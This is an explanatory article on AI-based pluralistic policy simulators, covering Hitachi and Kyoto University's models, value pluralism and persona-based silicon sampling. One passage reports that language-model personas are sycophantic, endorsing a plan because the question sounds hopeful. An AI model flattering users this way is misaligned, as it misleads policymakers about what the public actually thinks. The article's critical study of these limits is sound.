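# Pluralistic policy simulation with AI: how simulators that represent several groups' values are built and where they mislead

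## What a pluralistic policy simulator does

A pluralistic policy simulator shows how a policy fares for several groups of people, or by several values, without first merging the results into one score. For a road charge, it would describe the effects on night-shift cleaners, shopkeepers and people who live along the main road, and how each group would judge the charge, whereas a conventional cost-benefit analysis might give one net figure in pounds.

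Simulation has long been used in transport, public health and economic policy, as Luo, Arora and Guirado point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026). The newer ingredient is the language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue any text it receives. It can therefore answer a question in the manner of a person described to it. Kato, Owa and colleagues presented one such tool, the "pluralistic policy simulator" from Hitachi and Kyoto University, in *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025). Other builders call their tools AI councils, deliberation systems or pluralistic agents.

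### The parts, from options to verdict

The user first supplies the policy options. An option can be a sentence, a draft law or a set of numbers, and its form can affect whether the simulated citizens disagree. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents first drafted written rules on behalf of invented citizens. The citizens accepted almost anything, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Disagreement appeared when the researchers switched to budgets, in which 100% is divided among four priorities and more for one means less for another.

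The next component is the effect model, which estimates what a policy would cause. It can be a few equations, an agent-based model or a language model. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals (drivers, households, firms) follow rules and react to one another, so a traffic jam can emerge without anyone having programmed it. Policy-Cast, the system in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), uses a small language model to predict whether an organisation benefits from a policy. In the paper's worked example, the input describes a US federal pilot for shared AI research resources and the chipmaker NVIDIA's $30 million computing commitment to it. The model outputs "benefit", which matches the researched record. Because the input already included the commitment, the paper classes this as assessment after the fact, not as a forecast.

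Someone also has to define the stakeholder groups, the sets of affected people whom the simulator treats as one unit each. Policy-Cast works at three levels, from named organisations through 34 roles such as "chipmakers" to 12 broad categories, because single organisations appear in too few policies for a model to learn much about them. The grouping is done for this statistical reason, so members of a category may not want the same thing. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, let a language model propose the groups or let the user name them. They warn that if a group is missing from this list, no later step can recover its views.

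The value model represents how each group would judge the results. In many recent tools, it consists of personas. A persona is a description of a person that the user gives to a language model so that it answers as that person. Personas vary in detail. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares personas made of sex, age, education and region alone with personas that add a written portrait. A value model can also represent schools of thought or policy goals instead of people. KITA AI can analyze one set of proposals from the perspective of several philosophical traditions and the UN Sustainable Development Goals, and produce a separate report for each.

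Some tools include a discussion before evaluators judge the policy options. In the "AI Council" of *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), three AI agents each champion one option. Over three rounds, they write position papers, criticise the other two options, and answer criticisms of their own. Evaluators then receive the whole debate and judge the options independently. Each agent argues from its own standpoint (the security-minded one criticises options on grounds of safety), so the content of the debate depends heavily on which standpoints the designers chose.

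The simulator's last step either combines the groups' judgements or reports them side by side. Combining them requires an aggregation rule, a formula or procedure that turns the judgements into a ranking or a choice. Two reasonable rules can pick different winners from identical judgements. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report a failure to converge among their agents as a result, rather than forcing a winner.

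### Effects and judgements

What would the road charge do to the cleaners, and what would the cleaners think of it? Simulators often run these two questions together.

Suppose a cleaner has to drive to work because no bus runs at four in the morning, and the charge costs her £10 a shift. That cost is an effect, which the city could check against its payment records a year later. Whether cleaners oppose the charge is a separate question. Some may support it because they live by the main road and their children have asthma. A shopkeeper who gains customers may still call the scheme unfair to the cleaners. People judge policies partly by how they affect others, so a group's own gains and losses don't fully determine its opinion.

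Let E(p) be all the effects of policy p, and let V be one group's way of judging effects. The group's judgement is then J = V(E(p)). A designer who asks a persona whether it supports the charge gets J in one step. The answer still depends on the language model's assumptions about traffic and buses, but nobody can inspect them. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the error is in the predicted traffic or in how the cleaners would judge it. If the answer is right, two errors may have cancelled out. Designers can check E against a record of what later happened, but they need real members of the group to check V.

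*OmouAI* (2026), a system in which a user argues about a policy with personas, partly separates factual questions from value questions. It scores an empirical or predictive argument by the evidence the persona finds for it, and a normative argument by how far the persona's commitments endorse it. Each persona still weighs the evidence itself, so two personas can disagree about the facts of the same policy. This may be realistic, but it leaves the user without a single account of what the policy would do. In KITA AI the effect model is optional, and a run without it produces conflicting verdicts on consequences that nobody has modelled. Policy-Cast's "benefit" label leaves out judgements of fairness, since NVIDIA can gain from a programme that its rivals, or its own staff, think unfair.

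### The quarrel over a single score

Much of the case against a single score comes from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and that no "supervalue" absorbs them all. Its best-known advocate, the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin, held that liberty can conflict with equality, or mercy with justice, even when people understand both correctly. He also called such values incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he seems to have meant that they share no "common currency" for comparing their importance in the abstract.

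The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out a standard example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too. So neither is better, and they are not equal. The same reasoning applies to policy. If a plan that saves a wetland and a plan that builds 200 flats had exactly the same value, adding one more flat would make the housing plan better, and few people on either side would agree that it did.

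Not all philosophers accept the conclusion. John Broome and others attribute such cases to vagueness. They think "at least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and one of the ordinary relations may hold even though it is indeterminate which one does. Ruth Chang argues that the two careers stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", and so remain comparable. Others think we just know too little about the options.

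How much the incommensurability of values constrains a simulator depends on how strong the claim is. In its weak form, values have a fixed order of rank but no quantities, so a tool could rank policies but should not give them scores such as 7.4 out of 10. The moderate form denies any universal scale but lets people compare options case by case. According to the encyclopedia, this form is consistent with everything Berlin wrote from the 1930s on. It also gives the best argument for a pluralistic simulator, because someone weighing a particular case needs to see its elements separately. In the radical form, values cannot be compared at all, so even a perfect report would only prepare its readers for an arbitrary choice.

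Monists, who believe in one ultimate value such as well-being, need not object to separate columns. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains, a theory can hold that one thing makes actions right and still advise people to decide by some other procedure if that procedure works better. But monists can fairly reply that the single score at least produces a decision, while pluralists have to explain how their values compare.

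Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a formula that combines several objectives into one number a "commensurating function". In policy, the weights in such a formula are political choices. Luo and colleagues fear that a simulation may present questions about what a society owes its citizens as technical ones, and move authority from accountable policymakers to modelling teams and whoever commissions them. Without weights, a tool can still identify a Pareto improvement, an option at least as good as another on every count and better on at least one, but contested policies rarely offer one. Chang doubts that even such an option is always better overall, because more of one good can unbalance the whole.

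Pluralism is different from relativism. Berlin's model relativist says that he takes his coffee white, you take yours black, and neither preference is better. A pluralist, on Berlin's account, can understand why someone puts order above liberty, see both as genuine values, and still condemn slavery. The contrast is imperfect because one can also understand a taste for black coffee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin observes. A simulator's users can therefore report that groups disagree without holding that every group's verdict is equally good. Disagreement between groups also doesn't prove that values are plural, since two groups may share their values and differ over the facts. Conversely, one person may be torn between two values.

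### Three kinds of pluralism in AI systems

The last stage of training often pushes the language models inside these tools towards averaged human preferences. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) treats this as an unstated commitment to value monism. The 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues distinguishes three things a more pluralistic system might do instead.

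An Overton-pluralistic system gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For the road charge, it would set out the case for the charge, the case against it and the case for exempting night workers. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult, and a poor choice creates false balance. In the roadmap, reasonable answers include those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind them and those that significant parts of the population would accept.

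A steerable system responds faithfully from one stated perspective. For example, it could assess the charge as an association of disabled drivers would. The danger here is stereotyping, because a broad label hides the differences among the people it covers.

A system is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a specified population does. If 38% of the city's shopkeepers support the charge, about 38 of every 100 simulated shopkeepers should too. Its builders must choose which population to match, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often real people give each answer.

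A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it can list every argument without showing how many people hold each. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three under-specify how people organise and contest values in society. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, it calls for models of the power and institutional position behind opinions. In the road-charge case, a report might give hauliers and cleaners entries of equal length, although only the hauliers have a lobbyist at city hall.

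### Real deliberation and its price

Democracies already have ways to find out what people would think if they had the time and the facts. One is the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again to measure how their opinions changed. South Korea held such a poll in 2017 on the fate of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The committee running it drew its panel from the respondents to a first survey and surveyed the panel again in later waves.

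A citizens' assembly also starts with a lottery, usually adjusted so that the members resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear evidence, question witnesses and deliberate, often over several weekends. They then make recommendations, whereas a deliberative poll ends by measuring individual opinions again.

Either takes months of preparation and a lot of money. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned, brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 on a budget of about £520,000. Jang and colleagues note that the time and resources involved limit how often and on what scale anyone can run such a process.

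A simulator is appealing as a substitute for real deliberation, or at least as a rehearsal for it. Policymakers could see in advance which arguments come up, which groups might side together and where disagreement persists. Anthis and colleagues add that AI representatives could take people's views into far more discussions than those people could attend, including ones about technical subjects that would require training and choices that depend on information companies and governments cannot readily share. A rehearsal is worthwhile if it reveals one serious objection the organisers had missed, even if it misjudges how many people hold each view, but a substitute has to get those numbers right and also predict how people change their minds.

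Builders and critics of pluralistic policy simulators hold five main views of what the simulators are for. Kato and colleagues have participants build the model, link by link, from policy to result. Others want personas to stand in for the public, and hope researchers can use the output, in the words of *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use simulation to map disagreement, and caution against treating its output as a consultation of the population. Anthis and colleagues want agents to speak for particular people who have briefed them. Luo and colleagues oppose simulating any population that has not taken part in designing, validating and interpreting the simulation.

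## The view that participants should build the model themselves

Kato and colleagues argue that the people who deliberate over a policy should also map its consequences. In the road-charge example, cleaners, shopkeepers and residents would work on a diagram with boxes for the charge, traffic, night buses and children's asthma. They would connect the boxes with arrows and give each arrow a number for the strength of the effect. A computer would then work out what the whole diagram implies.

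The best argument for having participants build the model is that they can find its assumptions and dispute them. A cleaner who thinks the planners have overrated the night buses can point to that arrow in the diagram, lower its number and see whether the result changes. She can't do that with a persona, because nobody can inspect its assumptions. Two groups that disagree can each draw a diagram and compare them, and if the diagrams differ by a single arrow, the groups know what to measure. Participants also know things that planners don't, such as which bus never turns up.

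The diagram can still be wrong, because people can agree on a mistaken arrow and a bus company has a reason to exaggerate some arrows. Larger diagrams are also harder to debate. Residents could work through ten arrows in an evening, but probably not three hundred.

Researchers in participatory modelling were building models with the people concerned long before the current tools existed. French researchers developed one such method, companion modelling, in the 1990s for conflicts over water and land. Farmers and herders play a role-playing game about their own situation, while the researchers build an agent-based model alongside the game and revise the model with the players.

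### Japan in 2050

Hitachi and Kyoto University set up a joint laboratory in 2016. Its first large project was a study of whether Japanese society could sustain itself until 2050. *Policy Proposal AI Aiming at a Sustainable Future* describes how people handled the first and last stages and software handled the middle one.

In the first stage, experts at a workshop listed indicators such as GDP, the birth rate and healthy lifespan, merged those that overlapped, and drew the causal links between them. Their diagram had 149 indicators and 333 links. Each link had a strength, a time lag, and settings for how much these could vary. The software then ran the diagram from 2018 to 2052 with random variations, producing about 20,000 scenarios, which it sorted into 23 groups. It also ran the simulation backwards from 2052 to find when the groups had diverged, and made small changes at each of those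 points to see which indicators determined the path Japan took.

Finally, the experts judged the groups on eight indicators, including population, public finances, inequality and happiness. They saw two families of futures, one in which people concentrate in the big cities and one in which they spread out across the regions. They preferred the second. In the simulation, the two families diverge permanently after eight to ten years, so the experts urged Japan to choose between them within that time.

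The participants here were a few academics, who decided what could happen in the model. Hitachi's 2018 account credits four Kyoto researchers with the 149 indicators, while Yoshinori Hiroi, the professor who led the project, writes in *Multipolar Concentration* that he defined the factors he considered important.

All 20,000 scenarios also come from one diagram. Random draws can strengthen, weaken or delay an arrow, but they can't add one that the experts left out. Mine writes that the method lists futures "without omissions or bias", but this could be true only of the futures the diagram allows. Running many scenarios explores the experts' beliefs more thoroughly but doesn't test whether they are right.

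Koji Fukuda, a Hitachi researcher, recalled that drawing the diagram showed the people in the room influences between factors that had seemed entirely unrelated. A later, larger global version from Kyoto University (2025) has 294 indicators, which the researchers took from reports and databases of international organisations.

### Measured rivers and assumed residents

The laboratory's energy simulators are agent-based models of panels, turbines, batteries, households and power companies. Kyoto University's press release *カーボンニュートラルに向けた地域政策のシミュレーション方法を開発* (2021) presents the laboratory's "three-value simulator", a version that any region could adapt. The researchers simulated 100 households in a hypothetical region under 20,000 combinations of equipment and operation. They then ranked the combinations separately by the share of spending that stayed in the region, self-sufficiency in renewable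 power, CO2 emissions and cost.

A different kind of plan came first in each ranking. Plans with a lot of small hydropower kept the most money in the region, because local firms do the construction work, whereas solar panels mostly come from elsewhere. Plans that combined large batteries mainly with solar power were the most self-sufficient. Plans with a balanced mix of equipment had the lowest emissions, and the cheapest plans had little equipment and bought in the missing electricity. The four rankings show the trade-offs, and a town that built one of these plans could check the predictions against its meters and invoices.

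Owa, Miyakoshi and Kato (2023), in *Subjective-objective policy making approach*, tried to connect such a simulator to what residents value. They measured sunlight and river levels for about a year in Takaharu, a mountain town of about 10,000 people in southern Japan, and simulated 20,000 combinations of solar panels, small hydropower plants and batteries. The town mailed a questionnaire to all of its roughly 3,900 households and received 483 valid replies, of which the researchers could use 421.

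They used these replies to fit a regression, an equation that predicted how people rated their well-being from a weighted sum of eight other answers. With every answer scaled to a maximum of 1, health had a weight of 0.39, being well off compared with others in the district 0.25, making loved ones happy 0.16 and trust in neighbours 0.11. The two questions about the environment had weights of 0.004 and −0.005, which are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The equation accounted for 37% of the variation in well-being.

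The regression can't predict how a hydropower plant would change health, trust or wealth, so Owa and colleagues assumed these effects for three hypothetical types of resident. For type A, higher electricity prices make people poorer, and nothing else changes. Type B residents also take pride in renewable energy and become better off when money circulates locally. For type C, renewable energy weakens attachment to the district, but combined with local circulation of money, it builds trust between neighbours. For each type, the software picked the policy with the highest predicted well-being.

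The picks differ a great deal. Type A gets small installations that lower costs, and predicted well-being rises only from 0.702 to 0.704. Type B gets large solar installations, with predicted well-being of 0.768. Type C gets 100% renewable power at about four times the present cost, with predicted well-being of 0.912.

Most of these gains come from the assumptions. The equation for type C multiplies the average answer on trust by (1 + d)(1 + u), where d is the share of money that stays in the region and u is the share of power from renewables. This factor is about 3.3 for the chosen policy, and the answers only go up to 1, so any average above about 0.3 ends up beyond the top of the scale. Type B residents are supposed to gain from pride in renewable energy, but pride has a slightly negative weight in the regression, so more renewable energy slightly lowers their predicted well-being. Their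 whole gain comes from the assumption that local circulation makes them better off.

The residents of Takaharu answered questions about their lives, and the researchers guessed how energy policy would affect those answers. Owa and colleagues acknowledge that a real community contains more kinds of people than the three types they model, and recommend a separate forum for reaching agreement. Still, anyone with the published equations can find these faults quickly, which counts in favour of explicit models.

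### The simulator of 2025

In the 2025 system, Social Co-OS, participants begin by drawing a "logic model" themselves. This is a diagram that leads from policies through their outcomes to one overall goal. Several groups can each draw their own, and the software shows their results in different colours. Kato and colleagues demonstrate the system on an imagined village with abandoned farmland, neglected forests and empty houses.

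They then move to the pluralistic policy simulator and draw a second diagram. Its inputs are six sources of money. Arrows run from these through intermediate outcomes, such as business activity and the distribution of revenue, to three final boxes for social, environmental and economic value. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and +1. At this stage, the simulator is pluralistic in that it includes three kinds of value, and the stakeholder groups come in later.

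A policy enters the simulator as a set of funding shares. The four policies in the example have these:

| Source of money | A: farm and forest production | B: local energy | C: sale of local products | D: renovation and tourism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' fund | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| External capital | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Regional finance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Central finance | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
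| Municipal subsidy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Revenue from visitors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The policies in the diagram differ only in their funding mix, so a mushroom farm and a car park with the same funding would get the same scores.

The software turns the diagram into a polynomial, y_j = f(x_1, ..., x_n), where the x's are the funding shares and y_j is one of the three values. It then calculates the sensitivity of each value to each funding source, S_ji = dy_j/dx_i, which is how fast the value changes as that source's share grows.

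Suppose, for simplicity, that each box is the weighted sum of the boxes that feed it. Regional finance raises local business with a weight of 0.8, and local business raises social value with a weight of 0.5. Regional finance also raises household debt (0.3), which lowers social value (−0.4). To find how sensitive social value is to regional finance, one multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.28. If a shopkeeper persuades the group to halve the weight between regional finance and local business to 0.4, the sensitivity falls to 0.08. The method works best in cases like this, where everyone can see which belief the result depends on.

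Each sensitivity is a derivative that measures how social value changes when one source grows and the others stay fixed. But the shares in each column of the table add up to 1, so increasing one source means reducing another, and a planner needs the difference between their sensitivities. If regional finance has a sensitivity of 0.28 and the municipal subsidy one of 0.25, moving a tenth of the budget from the subsidy to regional finance adds only 0.003 to social value.

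In the worked example, external capital and central finance contributed mainly to economic value, while regional finance and municipal subsidies contributed to social and environmental value. Kato and colleagues conclude that A and C, which rely on local people and local money, offer a better balance than B and D. But that result was built into the model, because whoever set the weights on its arrows decided which funding contributes to which value.

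### What the triangle hides

The simulator plots each policy as a dot in a triangle whose corners stand for the three values. To place the dot, the software adjusts the values in two steps. First it divides each value by its range across the compared policies, the highest score minus the lowest. Then it divides the three results by their sum, so that they add up to 1:

Y'_j = y_j / (max y_j − min y_j), and then Y_j = Y'_j / (Y'_soc + Y'_env + Y'_eco)

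Two invented policies, P and Q, score (4, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 2) on social, environmental and economic value. Each range is 2, so the first step turns P into (2, 2, 2) and Q into (1, 1, 1). The second step turns both into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the centre of the triangle, although P scores twice as high as Q on every value.

Now someone adds a third policy, R = (3, 3, 12). The social and environmental ranges are still 2, but the economic range is now 10. P becomes (2, 2, 0.4) and then about (0.45, 0.45, 0.09). Its dot has moved far from the economic corner, although P itself has not changed. R lands at about (0.36, 0.36, 0.29), so the policy with by far the highest economic value appears to lean slightly away from the economy.

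Owa and colleagues had already noted that the triangle in the Takaharu study shows only proportions and can't express differences in magnitude. The 2025 system nevertheless uses balance as a mark of quality. Kato and colleagues describe a policy as highly effective if its inputs have high sensitivity and its three values are evenly distributed, and they use the results to help decide which options go forward. Q is as good as P when judged by balance. A participant could also make the other options look less commercial by adding one extremely profitable policy to the comparison.

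The formula also fails if all the policies score the same on one value, because it then divides by a range of zero. Weights can be negative, so a value can be negative too, which can put a dot outside the triangle.

These faults are easy to fix. The software could show the three raw values next to the triangle and measure them against a fixed reference, such as the village's present situation, so that adding an option wouldn't move the others. The four separate rankings from 2021 already avoid the first problem, because a plan that is worse on everything ranks lower in every list.

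### Is the model objective?

Participants draw the diagrams for both the logic model and the simulator's model, and the software turns both into polynomials and calculates their sensitivities in the same way. Yet Kato and colleagues call the logic model subjective and the simulator's model objective. "Objective" suited the Takaharu simulator better, since researchers had measured the sunlight and the rivers, but the 2025 example contains no such measurements. The "agents" in its "multi-agent model" are the boxes in the diagram, whereas the term usually refers to actors, such as households or firms, that react to one another.

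The last row of arrows in the second diagram expresses value judgements, so the word can't be defended by saying that this diagram is about money and outcomes while the first is about what a community wants. The village could later check how much new businesses raise its income, but how much a new business should count towards "social value" is a judgement that no measurement will settle. In the road-charge example's terms, the early arrows belong to the effect model E and the last ones to the value model V, but all of them have the same kind of weight. A retired forester and an energy company may agree on every effect and still want different numbers on the last arrows.

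"Explicit" would be a better word than "objective". A resident who hears that the computer's analysis of the policies is objective may hesitate to challenge an arrow that her neighbour has just made up. Kato and colleagues also plan to have software generate the simulator's inputs and select the options automatically. This would save work, but it would take away some of the choices that participants now make.

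### Agreement in an imagined village

In the final step of the deliberation, the stakeholder groups look for a consensus, meaning a compromise that nobody objects to strongly enough to refuse. *Composite Consensus-Building Process* (Asa, Kato and Mine, 2022) sets out the two main procedures. Both start with participants ranking the options, and in the first, each participant also marks the lowest-ranked option they would still accept.

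The first procedure looks for an option that everyone accepts. If there is none, it extends people's lists of acceptable options by as few steps in total as it takes to produce one. In the paper's example, the first participant ranks the options a, b, c and accepts a and b. The second ranks them b, c, a and accepts only b. The third ranks them c, a, b and accepts c and a. Majority voting would produce a cycle here, because two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Extending the third participant's list by one step makes b acceptable to all, so b wins even though it is that participant's last choice.

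This rule favors stubborn participants. If the third participant had accepted only c, then b and c would each have needed two steps and would have tied. Asa and colleagues also worry that the smallest total concession often falls on a minority. Their second procedure therefore searches every possible ranking (720 for six options) for one that requires about the same number of changes from each participant. A town's choice of rule can thus decide who gives way. If neither procedure brings agreement, a third creates a new option from the existing ones. In the 2025 system, it draws on highly ranked options and on the factors that participants consider important, such as jobs or conservation. People then discuss the proposals and approve or reject them.

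In the worked case, Kato and colleagues imagined a village and five groups: young and middle-aged farmers, families who had moved from the city, retired farmers and foresters, company staff, and local officials. The imagined groups settled on a combination of A and B, with crops on abandoned land and energy from crop residues and thinned wood. Kato and colleagues take this to indicate that diverse stakeholders reached a consensus. The case shows that the software can be used to take a policy from the first diagram to a final choice, but not that real farmers and energy companies would draw such diagrams or accept the result.

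The next stage of Social Co-OS fits badly with the argument for participation. The policy's operators give the people it affects a 15-question personality test, with their consent. A model then recommends ways to make those people more cooperative, such as creating a positive mood for landowners with individualistic personalities. A landowner who doubted the plan could dispute an arrow during the drawing, but at this stage the operators would treat the same reluctance as behaviour to change.

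Field trials of Social Co-OS were still a plan in 2025, and no results appear to have come out since, but related tools have been used in real towns. Hitachi's *AI Presenting Decarbonized Future Scenarios*, from February 2024, describes a workshop that produced about 300 indicators for one city and linked them with the help of city data, using old questionnaires for indicators that were hard to measure, such as "local patriotism". In May 2026 Hitachi began offering its scenario method to local governments on a full scale. Hitachi's *AIと未来シナリオのシミュレーション技術で、自治体の政策検討を支援する取り組みを本格開始* (2026) reports that the city of Iki, in Nagasaki, has used the method to check and revise its policies. Iki's causal model draws on past performance data and on surveys of residents and staff, so residents answer questions but don't necessarily draw the causal links themselves.

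Workshops with a local government on the island of Kyushu came closer to the ideal. Misa Owa described them at a symposium in March 2025, which Hitachi later wrote up. The participants discussed what sort of community they wanted to live in, chose the indicators that mattered for it, and used the resulting logic model to rank health and well-being policies. Owa reported that this helped them choose policies that suited the community better, but she did not compare their choice with one made in the ordinary way. She also said that people in the regions sometimes distinguish between locals and outsiders, which makes it hard for researchers to learn the truth without a go-between. Any links that residents don't disclose will be missing from their diagram.

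## The view that AI personas can stand in for the public

Drawing a causal diagram requires people willing to spend an evening on it. A survey takes less of each person's time, but it takes weeks to run, costs money and gets fewer replies than it used to. Some researchers therefore put survey questions to a language model, which answers as thousands of different personas. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named this method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*.

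Advocates of using AI personas to stand in for the public point first to speed and cost. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for a study in which GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, imitated each respondent to an earlier survey and described Democrats and Republicans. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, add that personas could represent people whom researchers struggle to recruit. Hundreds of millions of people wrote the text that language models learn from, and Moon and colleagues expect that text to include the voices of homeless, ill, disabled and imprisoned people.

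Personas can also answer many more questions than human respondents, who get tired. A council could ask 5,000 personas about 18 versions of the road charge (three prices, three starting times, with and without an exemption for night workers) before introducing it. A pollster would need a separate sample for each version, or respondents willing to answer questions about all 18.

The claim that personas can reach people whom surveys miss is the doubtful part of this case. People who rarely write online leave little text for models to learn from, and Jiang and Lin observe in *Simulating Social Perceptions with LLMs* that off-the-shelf models tend to reflect digitally active, highly educated people. Night cleaners whom a survey misses may also be missing from the training text.

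### Conditions for success

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes the general case for simulation. Its best evidence is a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments. On a correlation adjusted for measurement error, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.91, ordinary people 0.84, and two versions of GPT-3 −0.09 and 0.25. The paper describes 0.91 as 91% of the variation, but the share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is 83%. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is still a good reason to expect further improvement. However, the predictions were much worse for particular groups, which a pluralistic simulator has to represent, than for the whole population.

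The paper names five problems that researchers have to solve. One is that simulated people are too alike. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and wins that many points, plus 20 more for picking one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always picked 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. In a simulated city, the same tendency could leave out the minority of shopkeepers who like the charge.

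Personas can also be biased, meaning systematically wrong about a particular group. Fairness training can make this worse. A model that assumes half of all chief executives are women will simulate chief executives badly, since men ran about 90% of the Fortune 500 companies in 2024. Models are also sycophantic. Developers train them to please the user, so a persona may endorse a plan because the question sounds hopeful. The paper suggests asking the model to predict as an expert how a cleaner would answer, instead of telling it to be the cleaner.

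The two hardest problems are alienness and generalisation. Alienness means that a model may give human-looking answers for non-human reasons, as when it reproduces the broad pattern of results on a personality test but not people's answers to the individual questions. Generalisation is a problem because such a model could fail without warning in an unfamiliar situation, such as a new policy. The paper therefore encourages researchers to publish simulated results before anyone collects the human ones.

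In 2025 the paper described simulations as good enough for pilot studies and exploratory research, where a false lead does little harm. It counted complete studies that researchers could not run with people, such as a trial of a large government policy, among the most difficult uses. This use would appeal most to the council, and the paper makes it conditional on progress with all five problems. Researchers could check parts of such a simulation against smaller human studies, but not the whole.

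### Building a simulated public

The builder first takes a set of profiles from a census or a survey. For the road charge, these might be 200 cleaners, each with an age, a home district and a way of getting to work. The builder then turns each profile into a prompt:

> You are 44 and clean offices in the city centre at night. You rent a flat on the eastern edge of the city and drive to work. The council proposes a charge of £10 for each drive into the centre. Do you support or oppose the charge? Answer with one word.

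A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives "support" 0.27 and "oppose" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. Dividing 0.27 by 0.90, the total for the two answers, gives this persona a 0.30 probability of support. The builder repeats this for the other cleaners and averages the results.

The last step is to reweight the group to match the census. Say that 100 of the 200 cleaners drive and have an average probability of 20%, while the 100 who don't drive average 60%. The unweighted average is 40%. If the census shows that three quarters of the city's cleaners drive, the estimate for the group becomes 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%.

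Argyle and colleagues express overall support as the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(support | B) × P(B). A language model is a poor source for P(B), the share of people with each background, because internet users are not a cross-section of the population. The builder therefore takes those shares from a survey and uses the model only for P(support | B). This corrects for too many young graduates in the training text, but not for errors in the model's estimates of what a given group, such as cleaners, thinks.

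The estimate also depends on how the builder reads the personas' answers. If each of 100 cleaner personas has a 0.40 probability of supporting a policy, averaging the probabilities gives 40% support, but recording each persona's more likely answer gives zero. A builder without access to the probabilities can ask every persona the same question many times and count the answers. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports a comparison in which models did best when they stated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and worst when researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to words, though no method did well.

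Another option is to let the persona answer freely. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that converts each free answer to a rating based on its similarity to reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked the products with about 90% of the reliability that people show when asked twice. In *Too Open for Opinion*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the text itself, because fixed options hide views that the researcher did not foresee. Of the 53 simulation studies they reviewed, only 11 used any open text. The text may be more useful to a council than a rating, since a cleaner who "opposes" the charge might accept it if it ended at ten in the evening.

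### From a few facts to a life story

The first silicon samples used demographic and political facts. Argyle and colleagues described each American survey respondent to GPT-3 by up to ten traits, including race, age, ideology, party and churchgoing, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...". GPT-3 gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote, compared with 47.7% among the respondents themselves. For the 2020 election, a year after its training text ended, it gave him 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among respondents.

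GPT-3's answers matched the 2020 presidential votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of pure independents, which is barely better than chance. Presidential votes are easy to predict from party, but a road charge may divide people within each party. The result therefore gives a council little evidence that AI personas can predict what its residents think of a road charge.

Moon and colleagues replace the list of traits with a life story. They give the prompt "Tell me about yourself" to a base model, which has been trained on text but not yet trained to be a helpful assistant. One narrator, in their sixties, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. Such a story may never mention education or income, so the researchers ask the persona about them several times and record how often it gives each answer.

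These frequencies make it possible to match stories to real people. If a persona has a 0.8 probability of being a woman and a 0.5 probability of being over 60, the weight for matching it to a real woman over 60 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight. In Pew Research Center surveys, the stories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to that of real respondents than lists of traits did.

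Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, turned this method into a public website with 35,000 stories. They measured how far simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of real answers. On a Pew survey about politics, this distance was 0.346 with the better demographic prompt, 0.218 with the stories, and 0.091 for the human benchmark. The stories therefore closed about half of the gap to that benchmark, at least with the small model they used. Pew's own researchers answered "not really" when they asked in 2026 whether AI can stand in for survey-takers.

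The stories add variety and coherence, but no new facts about the population. The matching gives the simulated cleaners the right ages and incomes, but their politics and grievances still come from the model.

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) blames many failures of simulation on the use of assistant models, whose training suppresses the ambiguity and range of human speech. If Kang is right, much of the published criticism applies to models that are poorly suited to simulation. But developers of the strongest models now seldom release the base versions, which lack this training, so most builders of simulators have to use assistants.

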